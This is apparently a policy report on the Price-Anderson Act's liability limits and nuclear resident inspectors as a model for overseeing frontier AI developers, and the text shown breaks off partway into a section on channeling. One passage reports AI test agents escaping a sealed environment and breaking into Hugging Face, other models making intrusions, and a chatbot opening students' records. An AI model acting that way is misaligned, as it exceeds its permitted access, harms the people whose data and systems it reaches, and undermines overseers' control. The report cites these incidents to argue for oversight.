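# Nuclear liability limits and resident inspectors as a precedent for overseeing AI developers

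## What is the nuclear precedent, and why is it raised for AI companies?

The Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 American law, limits how much the owner of a nuclear reactor must pay the public after an accident. Under a separate program, permanent since 1978, federal inspectors work at the plants every day. Some writers and lawmakers have looked to one or both as a model for regulating the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

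Liability limits and resident inspectors could be combined in a similar arrangement for AI. The government would limit what an AI company owes for a catastrophe, and in return the company would accept inspectors on its premises and a license that the government can withdraw. This would protect the company from a lawsuit that would bankrupt it, and the public would benefit from having inspectors who may notice a danger before it causes an accident.

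Liability limits and resident inspectors have separate backers. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that AI developers should have limited liability and compulsory insurance, as nuclear plant operators do. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy plan, would place federal examiners inside AI companies, partly on the model of nuclear plants, but would not limit liability. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes giving companies legal protection in exchange for oversight, but private bodies would certify the companies, and the protection would cover only lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

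### How the law ordinarily deals with harm

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges developed much of it case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) identifies at least three purposes: to compensate the injured, deter dangerous conduct and punish wrongdoing.

The usual claim is negligence, which requires the injured person to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a real injury of a kind the defendant could have foreseen. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which researchers ask a new AI model to write a computer worm, to see whether it can. The worm escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. The owners could argue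 that the company failed to take reasonable precautions, but a negligence claim would fail if the company had taken all of them.

Under strict liability, defendants must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives two examples: rubble from someone's dynamite hits a passer-by, or a neighbor's pet tiger bites off a hand. Strict liability applies in both cases because the law treats blasting and keeping a tiger as abnormally dangerous. Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts could conceivably treat building frontier AI the same way, but they note that courts are slow to add activities to this category. A second kind of strict liability covers defective products, and it generally requires that the defendant sold the product.

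A company that loses a lawsuit pays compensatory damages, which aim to put the victim back where they were, and in bad cases punitive damages too. If the damages exceed the company's assets and insurance, it goes bankrupt, victims and other creditors divide what is left, and shareholders lose only their shares. Lawyers call a defendant in this position judgment-proof. Damages beyond what it owns do not deter it, so, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, the threat of a lawsuit cannot give a company enough financial reason to avoid a harm whose damages would exceed its assets.

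### What a cap, an indemnity and compulsory insurance each change

Some invented numbers help here. Suppose a company worth $10 billion, with no insurance, runs a one-in-a-thousand risk each year of causing $100 billion of damage. A liability cap is a legal maximum on what it must pay. An indemnity is a promise by someone else, here the government, to pay damages that the company owes. Compulsory insurance obliges the company to buy cover before it may operate. If the accident happens, the bill falls like this:

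| Rule | Company pays | Others pay | Victims go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $10 billion, all it has | Nothing | $90 billion |
| Cap of $2 billion | $2 billion | Nothing | $98 billion |
| Government indemnity for everything above $2 billion | $2 billion | $98 billion, from taxpayers | Nothing |
| Cap of $50 billion, with compulsory insurance up to the cap | Its yearly premiums | $50 billion, from the insurer | $50 billion |

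The rules also change the company's incentive to prevent an accident. Averaged over many years, the damage comes to $100 million a year, a thousandth of $100 billion. A safety system that removed the risk for $30 million a year would therefore be well worth buying for the public. But the company can lose only $10 billion, or $10 million a year on average, so on financial grounds it would turn the system down. A $2 billion cap reduces its average loss to $2 million a year. The indemnity reduces it just as much, although it leaves victims much better off. Economists call the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss moral hazard.

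Insurance influences the company before an accident. If the premium exactly matches the risk, the company pays $50 million a year for $50 billion of cover, whether or not an accident ever happens. If the insurer waives the premium for a company that installs the safety system, the system is worth its $30 million cost. To offer that waiver, the insurer has to know what precautions the company actually takes, which gives it a reason to send its own inspectors.

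Trout makes a related argument in favor of a cap. Bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so a cap set well above that limit, with insurance to match, puts more money at stake than nominally unlimited liability. A low cap without insurance puts less at stake. The effect of a cap on incentives therefore depends on its size and on who guarantees payment.

Price-Anderson combines all three devices, and Congress has changed the balance among them since 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes a law that both limits the industry's liability and makes sure that money for victims is readily available up to that limit. Critics regard the limit as a subsidy. Supporters answer that victims might wait longer, or get less, under ordinary tort law.

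### The nuclear arrangements in order

- **1954.** Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which let private companies own and run reactors under license from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC both promoted nuclear power and regulated it.
- **1957.** Congress added the Price-Anderson Act to the 1954 law.
- **1974.** In June the AEC began a two-year trial of resident inspection. It posted two inspectors where they could cover four reactor sites between them, according to GAO's *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a review by the audit office of Congress.
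- **1975.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the licensing and inspection of civilian reactors, under a 1974 law that split up the AEC.
- **1978.** The NRC started a permanent program of resident inspectors, employees whose daily workplace is one nuclear plant. The first postings covered about twenty sites.
- **1979.** On March 28, at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, a valve on the second reactor stuck open and cooling water drained away, while operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core melted, but the containment building held and little radiation escaped.
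- **1981.** By this year the NRC had residents at every operating plant site, in the account of the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The accident had sped up an expansion that was already under way.
- **2024.** Congress extended the NRC's authority to bring new reactors under Price-Anderson to the end of 2065.

### Frontier developers, and what outsiders can see of them

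A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Training means running enormous amounts of data through a model on specialized computers until it can do useful work, and few organizations can afford to do this at the frontier. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as examples, and says that these companies and their computing partners are spending hundreds of billions of dollars. A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would regulate the large developers themselves rather than particular models or uses. A reactor license similarly binds the company that operates the plant.

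Much of what AI companies do with their models happens before any customer is involved. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, for instance to write software or run experiments, often before public release and sometimes without one. Anyone can pay for access to a released model and test it for faults, but outsiders can't test a model that runs only on the developer's machines, and the developer also owns the logs that would show a fault. Product liability also fits internal deployment badly, since the company has sold nothing. Ramakrishnan lists internal deployment among the activities outside the natural scope of product liability.

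In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, the AI auditor Anna August (2026) describes how OpenAI's test agents, models that act on their own over many steps, escaped a sealed test environment in the summer of 2026. They then broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble weeks before outsiders learned of the break-in. Anthropic later discovered intrusions by its own models. August argues that outsiders generally learn of an AI system's failures only if the people who built it choose to disclose them. August had found the same problem at a university, where a chatbot for general questions had been opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed the chatbot and kept no official record of the incident.

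In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that developers have many times run models internally without safeguards. Outsiders would struggle to confirm or refute this because the developers hold the evidence. In September 2026, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the models could do. The coalition asked for independent examination of models before companies deploy them, both internally and externally.

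### Why people compare the two industries

Nuclear power and frontier AI development both involve few firms, and a single failure in either could do great damage. The United States has 95 commercial reactors under the shared part of the Price-Anderson scheme, few enough for a regulator to know each one individually, and there are even fewer frontier AI developers. A government could post a resident inspector at every company that trains the most advanced models, though not at every business that uses AI.

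The losses are rare, which makes them hard to price. According to the Congressional Research Service, no American reactor accident since 1957 has cost the public more than the first layer of insurance could cover, yet media reports put the public damage from the 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan above $90 billion. Car insurers can set premiums from millions of past crashes, but reactor insurers have very few severe accidents to count and must reason from how a plant might fail. Trout expects the same of AI and sees its risks as being as large and uncertain as those of nuclear power when it was new, though the size of AI's worst case is still a forecast.

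The people who understand a particular reactor best work for its owner, and the NRC built its system around that. Greher, Thompson and Slider (1980) write in *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program* that, under the agency's basic philosophy, the owner is responsible for running the plant safely and the NRC makes sure the owner does so. Resident inspectors let the agency watch work directly and depend less on the owner's paperwork. The imbalance in knowledge may be worse with AI. Ramakrishnan observes that society relies heavily on frontier developers to discover and understand the dangers of their own products, but that the prospect of lawsuits discourages them from looking, because what they find and disclose can be used against them in court. Partly for this reason, Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work in advance, whatever the liability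 rule.

Some of the comparisons to nuclear power come from people who have worked in AI, and they are more general than a proposal about liability or inspectors. David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's main safety framework and has since left the company. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he argued in *The Atlantic* that AI laboratories should have redundant safeguards, as aviation and nuclear power do, so that one human error does not lead to disaster. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj describes the largest AI firms as hostages of one another and sees the way the nuclear industry came to regulate itself as a blueprint.

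Who should pay has also become a political question. Eastland (2026) reported in October that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill that does the opposite of limiting liability. It would hold frontier developers strictly liable and void any contract that forces others to indemnify them.

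### Two arrangements, about twenty years apart

The liability limit and resident inspectors came too far apart to fit a single bargain very well. Congress limited reactor owners' liability in 1957 through the Price-Anderson Act, but the trial of resident inspectors began in 1974 and the permanent program in 1978. The first owners covered by the act already needed a license under a 1954 law, but no federal inspector was stationed at their plants.

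The stated reasons differ too. Greher and colleagues trace the resident inspector program to an early 1974 idea for making better use of inspectors' time, and the NRC was persuaded by the prospect of more hours on site, better knowledge of each plant and quicker awareness of problems. They do not mention liability in their history of the program. None of this rules out a looser connection. Congress has renewed Price-Anderson since the residents arrived, and a legislature may accept a liability limit more readily when it trusts the regulator. But the claim that Congress limited liability in exchange for resident inspectors needs evidence, and the first place to look is the debate over the 1957 law.

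## Was the liability limit of 1957 given in exchange for oversight?

The debate behind the 1957 law was mostly about insurance. The government wanted private companies to build reactors, but the companies could not buy enough insurance and warned that they would not build without it. Congress added oversight to the bill late, after a dispute over a reactor near Detroit. *Controlling the Atom*, a 1984 history by George Mazuzan and J. Samuel Walker, follows the debate through Atomic Energy Commission and congressional files.

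### How the AEC licensed a reactor

Licensing under the 1954 Atomic Energy Act had two steps. A company first applied for a construction permit. It had to describe the reactor and its hazards and show that it had the skill and money to build it, partly because legislators feared that a poor company would take shortcuts. The AEC's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a part-time panel of outside experts, reviewed the application. Much of the review happened in private meetings that began before the company formally applied. If the commissioners approved, the company could build the plant. It then applied for an operating license, which allowed it to load fuel and start the reactor.

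Few detailed safety standards existed, so approval depended heavily on engineers' judgment. The AEC could also grant a conditional permit while questions about a design remained open, if it had reasonable assurance that the company would answer them later. This suited a new industry that was trying out many designs, but it put off some of the hardest questions until after the company had spent its money.

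The 1954 law directed the AEC, which also had to promote nuclear power, to regulate early power reactors no more than public health and safety required. From 1955 a single division of the agency both licensed reactors and encouraged companies to build them.

Licensing did not settle who would pay for an accident. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown 2021), a study for a group of Energy Department contractors, describes how the government often indemnified the companies that ran its nuclear plants during the Second World War. The new private owners had no such indemnity. They leased their fuel from the government, and the 1954 law made them agree that the government would owe nothing for damage the fuel caused.

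### What the insurers offered and what the builders refused

In March 1955 the AEC gave security clearances to ten insurance executives so they could study its records and visit its plants. They reported in June that a catastrophe was unlikely but could be worse than anything known in industry. They worried most about harm to people and property outside the plant. By October they thought insurers could probably offer $25 million of liability cover per plant.

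Insurers organized pools in which many companies each took a share of the risk, so that they could offer more coverage than a few companies could carry. By May 1956, three pools together expected to offer $60 million to $65 million for each nuclear plant. The most that any other American industry had been able to buy was $15 million.

The insurance executives also called it "absolutely necessary" that the AEC's Safeguards Committee, or a body like it, keep working, and that companies meet strict safety standards before they got a license. This is probably the best early evidence of a link between cover and oversight. But the request came from the insurers, who would have to pay if the AEC approved a bad reactor, and they were asking the AEC to continue a review it already carried out.

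Reactor builders became more insistent as the debate went on. Francis McCune of General Electric had warned Congress before the 1954 law passed that an accident could cost more than any contractor or insurer owned. In 1955 Hudson Searing, the president of Consolidated Edison, a New York utility, said the lack of insurance would not delay his company's reactor. At a closed seminar with legislators in March 1956, he said the company would build the reactor but would not fuel it until someone solved the insurance problem. Other utilities said they would not start construction. A year later McCune told Congress that General Electric would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois if no liability law passed. All of the company's contracts for civilian nuclear work had a clause that let it do so.

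These warnings came from people who stood to gain from the cover, and some legislators were skeptical. Chet Holifield, a California Democrat, said in 1955 that companies which had campaigned for private nuclear power "are suddenly becoming a little coy." A panel appointed by Congress reported in January 1956 that it would be at least two or three years before a lack of insurance could delay anyone. When the first liability bill failed that summer, industry representatives assured the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, that the wait would not impede their reactors. Companies would quite plausibly have refused to operate large reactors without more cover, but it is less clear that they would have stopped building them, because they kept investing for another year while expecting a law to pass.

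### Where the $500 million limit came from

In early March 1956, Representative Melvin Price, an Illinois Democrat, proposed a government indemnity for whatever the insurance did not cover, and Representative Sterling Cole, a New York Republican, proposed capping liability at twice what the plant had cost to build. At about the same time, lawyers at Columbia University argued in a study published for an industry group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, that the AEC had a duty to see that accident victims were compensated. Mazuzan credits their report with moving the debate beyond protecting companies.

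The AEC wanted an indemnity with no upper limit. Its staff argued that nobody could calculate the worst possible accident, so any figure would be arbitrary and might be too low to compensate victims fully. Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico disagreed, and doubted that Congress would pass "a blank check." He had owned an insurance agency, and he chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC. His staff director, James Ramey, suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion.

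AEC commissioner Willard Libby then weakened the agency's argument. He told the Joint Committee in May 1956 that if a reactor producing 100,000 kilowatts of heat released all its radioactive material, property damage would be between $50 million and $200 million. Anderson asked why, in that case, the AEC could not accept a ceiling. A month later the AEC sent new figures for the larger reactors that utilities were planning. For a plant producing 200,000 kilowatts of electricity, as Dresden would, it estimated damage of $180 million to $900 million. The top of that range was well above the $560 million that insurers and the government would together provide, but the committee kept its limit.

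The price of the indemnity was no more precise. The AEC's staff thought it impractical to base any charge on the actual risk, and the AEC planned to charge only for its paperwork until the Bureau of the Budget objected that free protection would be a subsidy. The final law set a maximum fee of $30 a year for every thousand kilowatts of heat. By the AEC's rule of thumb of four kilowatts of heat for each kilowatt of electricity, Dresden would have owed at most $24,000 a year for up to $500 million of government cover. The insurers' provisional quotation for Dresden's private liability cover was $250,000 a year. The gap between the two prices doesn't measure the subsidy, because the government's cover started at $60 million, a level few accidents would ever reach, and so should have cost less per dollar than private cover that started at zero.

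The Joint Committee approved a bill along these lines in June 1956, with no requirement for public hearings or published safety reports. The bill failed because of a separate dispute over whether the AEC should build power reactors itself. Many Democrats wanted it to, under a bill that Holifield had written with Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee. The House rejected that bill in July by 203 votes to 191, and Democratic leaders then refused to bring the liability bill to a vote. If Congress came close to any exchange in 1956, it was liability protection for private companies in return for government-built reactors.

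### The quarrel over the Fermi reactor

Meanwhile the AEC was considering an application from the Power Reactor Development Company, a group led by the head of Detroit Edison, to build a reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The reactor, later named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, was a fast breeder, which turns some of its uranium into plutonium and so makes at least as much fuel as it uses. It would be cooled by liquid sodium, which can burn or explode if it touches air or water. Experience with breeders was scarce and not very encouraging. In November 1955 the core of a small experimental one in Idaho had partly melted within two seconds during a test.

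On June 6, 1956, the Safeguards Committee advised the AEC that not enough was known yet to give assurance that the reactor could run at that site "without public hazard." It doubted that the necessary research would be finished before the planned opening. The AEC's staff agreed that questions remained but was more hopeful that the company would answer them before it applied for an operating license. In August the commissioners voted three to one to issue a conditional construction permit.

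The AEC's handling of the committee's letter caused as much trouble as the permit. In late June, with the application still undecided, Strauss told a House subcommittee that he would attend the groundbreaking. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the letter's conclusions aloud to the same subcommittee. Michigan's governor asked for the full letter, and the AEC refused. It gave the Joint Committee a copy but asked it to keep the letter confidential, and the Joint Committee sent the copy back. The AEC released the letter in October, two months after issuing the permit.

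The case showed how the AEC's duties to promote and regulate nuclear power could conflict. In 1955 the agency had picked this project for its program to develop private nuclear power, and its own laboratories were to do some of the safety research. It then had to decide whether the project was safe enough to license. Mazuzan describes people at the AEC who took safety seriously but disagreed about how soon research would settle the open questions. But the secrecy made the AEC look overzealous as a promoter, and it began to lose credibility as a regulator.

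Labor unions challenged the permit, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1961. The majority held that the AEC could postpone its final safety finding until the operating license stage. Justice William Douglas dissented, arguing that once a company has spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant."

In response to the permit, Anderson asked his staff to study three changes: a public hearing on every reactor application, publication of the safety reports, and a separation of regulation from promotion. The AEC opposed all three. It argued that compulsory hearings would cause delay and that experts would be less candid if their reports were public. Its officials said a separate regulator would struggle to recruit good engineers and would lose daily contact with the AEC's laboratories. Anderson's staff accepted this last argument for the time being but expected it to weaken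 once nuclear power became a commercial business. Congress did not split up the AEC until 1974, when it passed the law that created the NRC. The same law put a forerunner of the Energy Department in charge of the AEC's own contractors.

### WASH-740 and the vote in 1957

The delay gave the AEC time to produce the better damage estimate that Anderson had requested in July 1956. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory delivered it in March 1957 in a report known by its document number, WASH-740. WASH-740 considered three accidents at a hypothetical reactor that produced 100,000 to 200,000 kilowatts of electricity, stood thirty miles from a major city, and had run for 180 days, long enough to build up nearly its full load of radioactive material.

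In the mildest hypothetical accident, the containment building would hold and the public would suffer no injuries. In the second, gases, iodine and a little strontium would escape and kill between 2 and 900 people. In the worst, half the radioactive material would escape. It would kill up to 3,400 people, injure up to 43,000, and do between $500,000 and $7 billion of damage to property, depending largely on the weather. The report warned that these figures were rough approximations and that an even worse combination of conditions was possible.

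Experts were less sure how likely such accidents were, and some refused to give odds. Those who answered put the chance of a major release outside the containment at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year, numbers that WASH-740 said had "no demonstrable basis in fact." At the most pessimistic of these odds, a hundred reactors would have one such accident every thousand years. If it killed 3,000 people, the average would be three deaths a year. Each American's annual chance of dying this way would be about one in 50 million, compared with about one in 5,000 for dying in a car accident. The comparison may have reassured people who lived near reactors, but it had little bearing on the size of the liability limit, which matters only when an accident happens. The worst-case estimate of $7 billion in property damage was more than twelve times the $560 million of planned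 cover.

WASH-740 therefore supported the AEC's original argument for an indemnity without a limit. The AEC had already dropped that argument to get a bill passed, and Strauss told the Joint Committee that the study showed why Congress should act soon. Holifield drew the opposite lesson from the study. He had warned in 1956 that the bill would encourage companies to take undue risks with public safety, and noted that "hardheaded insurance companies" would not cover the full loss. He now also cited the $7 billion and argued that power reactors should be built on isolated sites.

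At hearings on March 25–27, 1957, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy considered the liability bills together with an oversight bill that Anderson had introduced four days earlier. His bill required public hearings and published safety reports. The title of the committee's hearing record, *Governmental Indemnity and Reactor Safety* (1957), includes both subjects. Representatives of the insurance pools supported Anderson's bill, as did McCune of General Electric and the president of the electrical manufacturers' association. A lawyer for the AFL-CIO, the labor federation, said that Congress should not pass the liability bill without Anderson's. The AEC was the main opponent of Anderson's bill.

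The Joint Committee then merged the bills. The AEC's general manager still thought the oversight clauses would cause delay and extra work, but he advised the commissioners to accept them, and they did. In the House, Holifield proposed barring the AEC from issuing a license after a negative report from the Safeguards Committee. The House rejected this and passed the bill by voice vote on July 1. The Senate followed on August 16, according to EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability*, and President Eisenhower signed it on September 2.

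### What the law required, and of whom

The text that the U.S. Congress enacted as *Public Law 85-256* (1957) put some duties on reactor owners and others on the AEC:

| Requirement | Who had to meet it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Get a license to build and run a reactor | Owner | 1954 law |
| Carry liability insurance or other financial protection as a condition of the license | Owner | 1957 law |
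| Sign an indemnity agreement and pay a yearly fee | Owner | 1957 law |
| Review every power reactor application and report publicly, except for classified matter | Safeguards Committee | 1957 law; the committee already existed, but the AEC had treated its reports as internal |
| Hold a public hearing on every power reactor application | AEC | 1957 law |
| Keep an inspector at each plant | Nobody | Not in the 1957 law |

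For plants of 100,000 kilowatts of electricity or more, the insurance had to be the most that private insurers would sell. Above that, the government promised up to $500 million per accident, and the law capped total liability at the sum of the two. The cap and the indemnity protected anyone who might be liable, including manufacturers such as General Electric. (Reactor owners have since taken over the government's layer through retrospective premiums, which each of them would owe after an accident at any covered plant, at a yearly rate that the Congressional Research Service puts at no more than $24.7 million per reactor.)

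Two other details bear on whether the limit was part of a bargain. The indemnity applied to licenses issued since August 30, 1954, so it also protected companies that already had one. The law also had no clause withdrawing the protection from an owner who broke a safety rule. The AEC could refuse or revoke a license, but after an accident the same liability limit applied however careless the owner had been.

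### Was it a bargain?

There is some truth to the idea that the limit was given in exchange for oversight. From 1957, an owner needed financial protection and an indemnity agreement to hold a power reactor license, and the same act that limited liability also opened the licensing process to the public. The AEC also made a political trade, accepting oversight clauses it disliked because it wanted the liability law.

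But the regulator made the concession in that trade. Leading companies in the nuclear and insurance industries supported both limited liability and oversight, and the owners did not have to be persuaded to accept oversight in return for the limit. Anderson thought more open licensing would help the industry by increasing public trust in it. The new requirements for hearings and reports placed some burden on applicants, who might wait longer for a license. But they mainly governed how the AEC reached its decisions, and they gave it no new presence inside working plants.

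The failed 1956 bill is stronger evidence against a bargain. The Joint Committee had been ready to limit liability without any of the oversight clauses and added them only after the Fermi dispute. If the bill had come to a vote and passed, owners would have had the same $500 million of protection under the licensing rules of 1954.

Resident inspectors are even less connected to the deal, since they came two decades later and for other reasons. In 1957 Congress wanted the industry to build reactors. The act's stated purpose is to protect the public and "to encourage the development of the atomic energy industry," and the industry had threatened throughout the debate not to build. The limit is better described as an inducement to build, in a law that also tightened the regulator's procedures.

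### The 1988 penalties for Energy Department contractors

A more explicit exchange came in 1988 and involved the contractors that the Energy Department pays to run its nuclear weapons plants and laboratories. These contractors had been eligible for an indemnity under Price-Anderson since 1957. Unlike commercial reactor owners, they did not have to buy their own insurance, so they had no premium to keep down and no insurer checking their precautions.

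In 1988 Congress made the indemnity compulsory in every Department of Energy contract that carried a risk of a nuclear accident. It also raised the amount from $500 million to $9.43 billion, according to the department's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023); Brown puts the new figure at about $7.3 billion. The same amendments made indemnified contractors, and their subcontractors and suppliers, subject to civil penalties for breaking the department's nuclear safety rules. Because the indemnity was compulsory, a contractor could not turn it down to avoid the penalties.

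Some legislators wanted contractors to be more accountable for accidents they caused. Congress settled on penalties after rejecting subrogation, a harsher proposal under which the government would pay the victims and then recover money from the contractor. Congress also refused to exclude gross negligence or willful misconduct from the indemnity. Contractors had said they would not work for the department without this kind of protection, and Brown argues that the department would then have had to rely on federal employees or on less competent firms with too few assets to pay damages. Brown's clients had an obvious interest in that argument. Still, penalties have an advantage over subrogation in preventing accidents, because the department can impose them for a broken rule before anyone is hurt.

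The 1988 amendments exempted seven named entities from penalties, and nonprofit educational institutions had theirs canceled automatically. Congress ended both arrangements in 2005 but capped a nonprofit contractor's penalties at the fees it earned in the contract year of the violation. The 2005 law also set the indemnity at $10 billion.

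## Who pays after a reactor accident, and up to what sum?

Reactor owners and their insurers would pay for about the first $16.3 billion of public damage. The government's 1957 promise of $500 million no longer applies to large reactors, because the owners' retrospective premiums have replaced it. Nobody is legally required to pay for damage above the limit, although Congress has committed to review such an accident and compensate the public.

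### The layers of cover

The first layer still equals the most liability insurance private companies will sell. According to the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, that amount rose from $450 million to $500 million in January 2024. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a one-reactor site at about $1.1 million in 2025.

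*The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress that a contractor prepared for the NRC, describes how ANI spreads the risk. In 2019 the pool had 23 member companies, each responsible only for its own share of a loss. They kept 66 percent of the risk, passed 27.1 percent to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), and passed the rest to reinsurers around the world. Because the nuclear utilities own NEIL, even the first layer depends partly on the industry's own money.

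The second layer is collected only after an accident. If damages exceed $500 million, the owners of all large reactors owe retrospective premiums of up to $158.0 million for each reactor they have. If claims exceed both layers, a surcharge of up to 5 percent raises the maximum to $165.9 million per reactor. ANI would collect the money. The pool has 95 reactors, of which 94 are operating and one, San Onofre 1 in California, has closed.

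Owners would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so the standard premium of $158.0 million would take more than six years to pay. At that limit, all the owners together would contribute about $2.3 billion a year. Spreading the payments keeps an accident at one plant from bankrupting owners elsewhere. Arceneaux and colleagues examined the finances of selected owners and estimated that those owners could afford yearly assessments of $20 million to $50 million. If some owners failed to pay, ANI would advance up to $30 million after a single accident, little more than one year's payment for one reactor, and recover it later.

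The liability cap is the sum of the two layers. If a federal court finds that claims may exceed the cap, the President must send Congress an estimate of the damage, suggest sources of money and propose a plan for "full and prompt compensation." Total payments can't exceed 15 percent of the cap until the court approves a plan for dividing the fund or finds that further payments won't prejudice a later plan. The Congressional Research Service notes that the act doesn't specify where Congress would get any additional money. Congress could use general taxes or impose a new charge on reactor owners, and it could also approve less than the victims need.

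Arceneaux and colleagues explain that the federal indemnity for large operating reactors effectively ended in 1982. Since then, victims of an accident at one of these reactors could not collect from the Treasury unless Congress passed a law to pay them. Some descriptions make the government's commitment sound firmer than this. Environment America, which opposes the cap, says in *Feds extend nuclear power subsidy* that taxpayers cover whatever the industry does not, and the Congressional Research Service describes the NRC as indemnifying owners against awards above the limit.

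### A $40 billion accident

When reactor owners apply to renew their licenses, they estimate the damage from various accidents. Arceneaux and colleagues collected the most extreme estimate of off-site economic costs from each of these studies, and the estimates ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. A $40 billion accident would be very unlikely, but it falls within that range.

Suppose such an accident happens at a site with one reactor, and its owner has no others. On the Congressional Research Service's 2025 figures, the bill would fall like this:

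| Who pays | How the sum arises | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| ANI and its reinsurers | The site's insurance policy | $500 million |
| Owner of the damaged reactor | One retrospective premium with surcharge | $165.9 million |
| Owners of the other 94 reactors | 94 premiums of $165.9 million | $15.59 billion |
| Nobody, unless Congress acts | $40 billion less the $16.26 billion above | $23.74 billion |

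The two layers, insurance and the owners' payments, would cover about 41 percent of the damage, but they would pay only about $2.8 billion, or 7 percent, in the first year.

The owner of the damaged reactor would pay 0.4 percent of the damage, the same share as the owner of any other single reactor. A company with twenty reactors would owe $3.3 billion whether the accident happened at its own plant or a competitor's, because retrospective premiums depend on how many reactors a company owns, not on fault. The owner at fault would also lose its reactor and have to clean up the site, but those costs fall outside the Price-Anderson Act.

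The cap applies per nuclear incident, so an accident involving several reactors could have a higher total limit. The Congressional Research Service calculates that simultaneous releases from three reactors at one site, as happened at Fukushima, would have a limit of $47.8 billion. Every owner would then owe three premiums for each of its reactors.

### How the owners replaced the government

In 1965 Congress decided that the government's $500 million share of the original $560 million limit would shrink by a dollar for every dollar of private cover above $60 million. Insurers increased their cover slowly, and ten years later the government was still responsible for most of the total.

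In 1975 Congress created the retrospective premium, initially capped at $5 million per reactor. It left the liability limit at $560 million, so each newly licensed reactor reduced the government's share by $5 million. That share reached zero in November 1982, when the NRC licensed the eightieth large reactor. Eighty premiums came to $400 million, and insurance covered the remaining $160 million.

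| Date | Insurance | Owners' retrospective premiums | Government indemnity | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | None | $500 million | $560 million |
| 1966 | $74 million | None | $486 million | $560 million |
| November 1982 | $160 million | $400 million | None | $560 million |
| 1988 | $200 million | $7.14 billion | None | $7.34 billion |
| October 2020 | $450 million | $12.94 billion | None | $13.4 billion |
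| February 2025 | $500 million | $15.76 billion | None | $16.3 billion |

The limit stayed at $560 million for 25 years while prices rose. Arceneaux and colleagues calculate that it fell from about $5 billion to $1.48 billion in 2019 dollars. Taxpayers' exposure ended during this period, but victims' protection lost about 70 percent of its value. Congress made up for this in 1988, when it raised the maximum premium from $5 million to $63 million per reactor, tied that maximum to inflation, and limited each reactor's payments to $10 million a year. It also added the 5 percent surcharge.

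Private insurance has not grown in real terms. The $60 million that insurers offered in 1957 was worth about $546 million in 2019 dollars, more than the $450 million they offered in 2019. The growth in total coverage since 1957 has come from reactor owners' promises to pay one another's damages.

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 raised the maximum premium to $95.8 million and the yearly limit to $15 million, and tied the yearly limit to inflation as well. It also made an exception for small modular reactors, which companies would install in groups. Several reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts at one site count as one if their combined capacity is no more than 1,300 megawatts. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would therefore owe at most $165.9 million after an accident at another plant, while six separate large reactors could owe nearly $1 billion.

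Reactors below 100 megawatts are still covered by an arrangement similar to the one from 1957. Their owners buy between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, depending on the reactor's size and the population nearby, and do not pay retrospective premiums. The government would cover further damage up to a total of $560 million. For one plant design that the NRC was reviewing in early 2025, a single policy of up to $74 million would cover six reactors of 77 megawatts each.

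The latest extension, to the end of 2065, came in the Further Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service and the NRC. Picon (2024), in *Spending package would extend nuclear insurance backstop*, reported that legislators had put it in a package of six spending bills, which President Biden signed on March 23. The extension was not part of the ADVANCE Act, a separate nuclear law he signed in July. Expiry would have affected only new reactors, because those already in the scheme keep their protection for as long as they operate.

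### Channeling

Suppose a reactor accident begins with a defective pump. Under ordinary tort law, victims might sue the owner, the pump's manufacturer, the engineers who designed the cooling system and the contractor who maintained it. Each defendant would blame the others, and the one most at fault might have little money.

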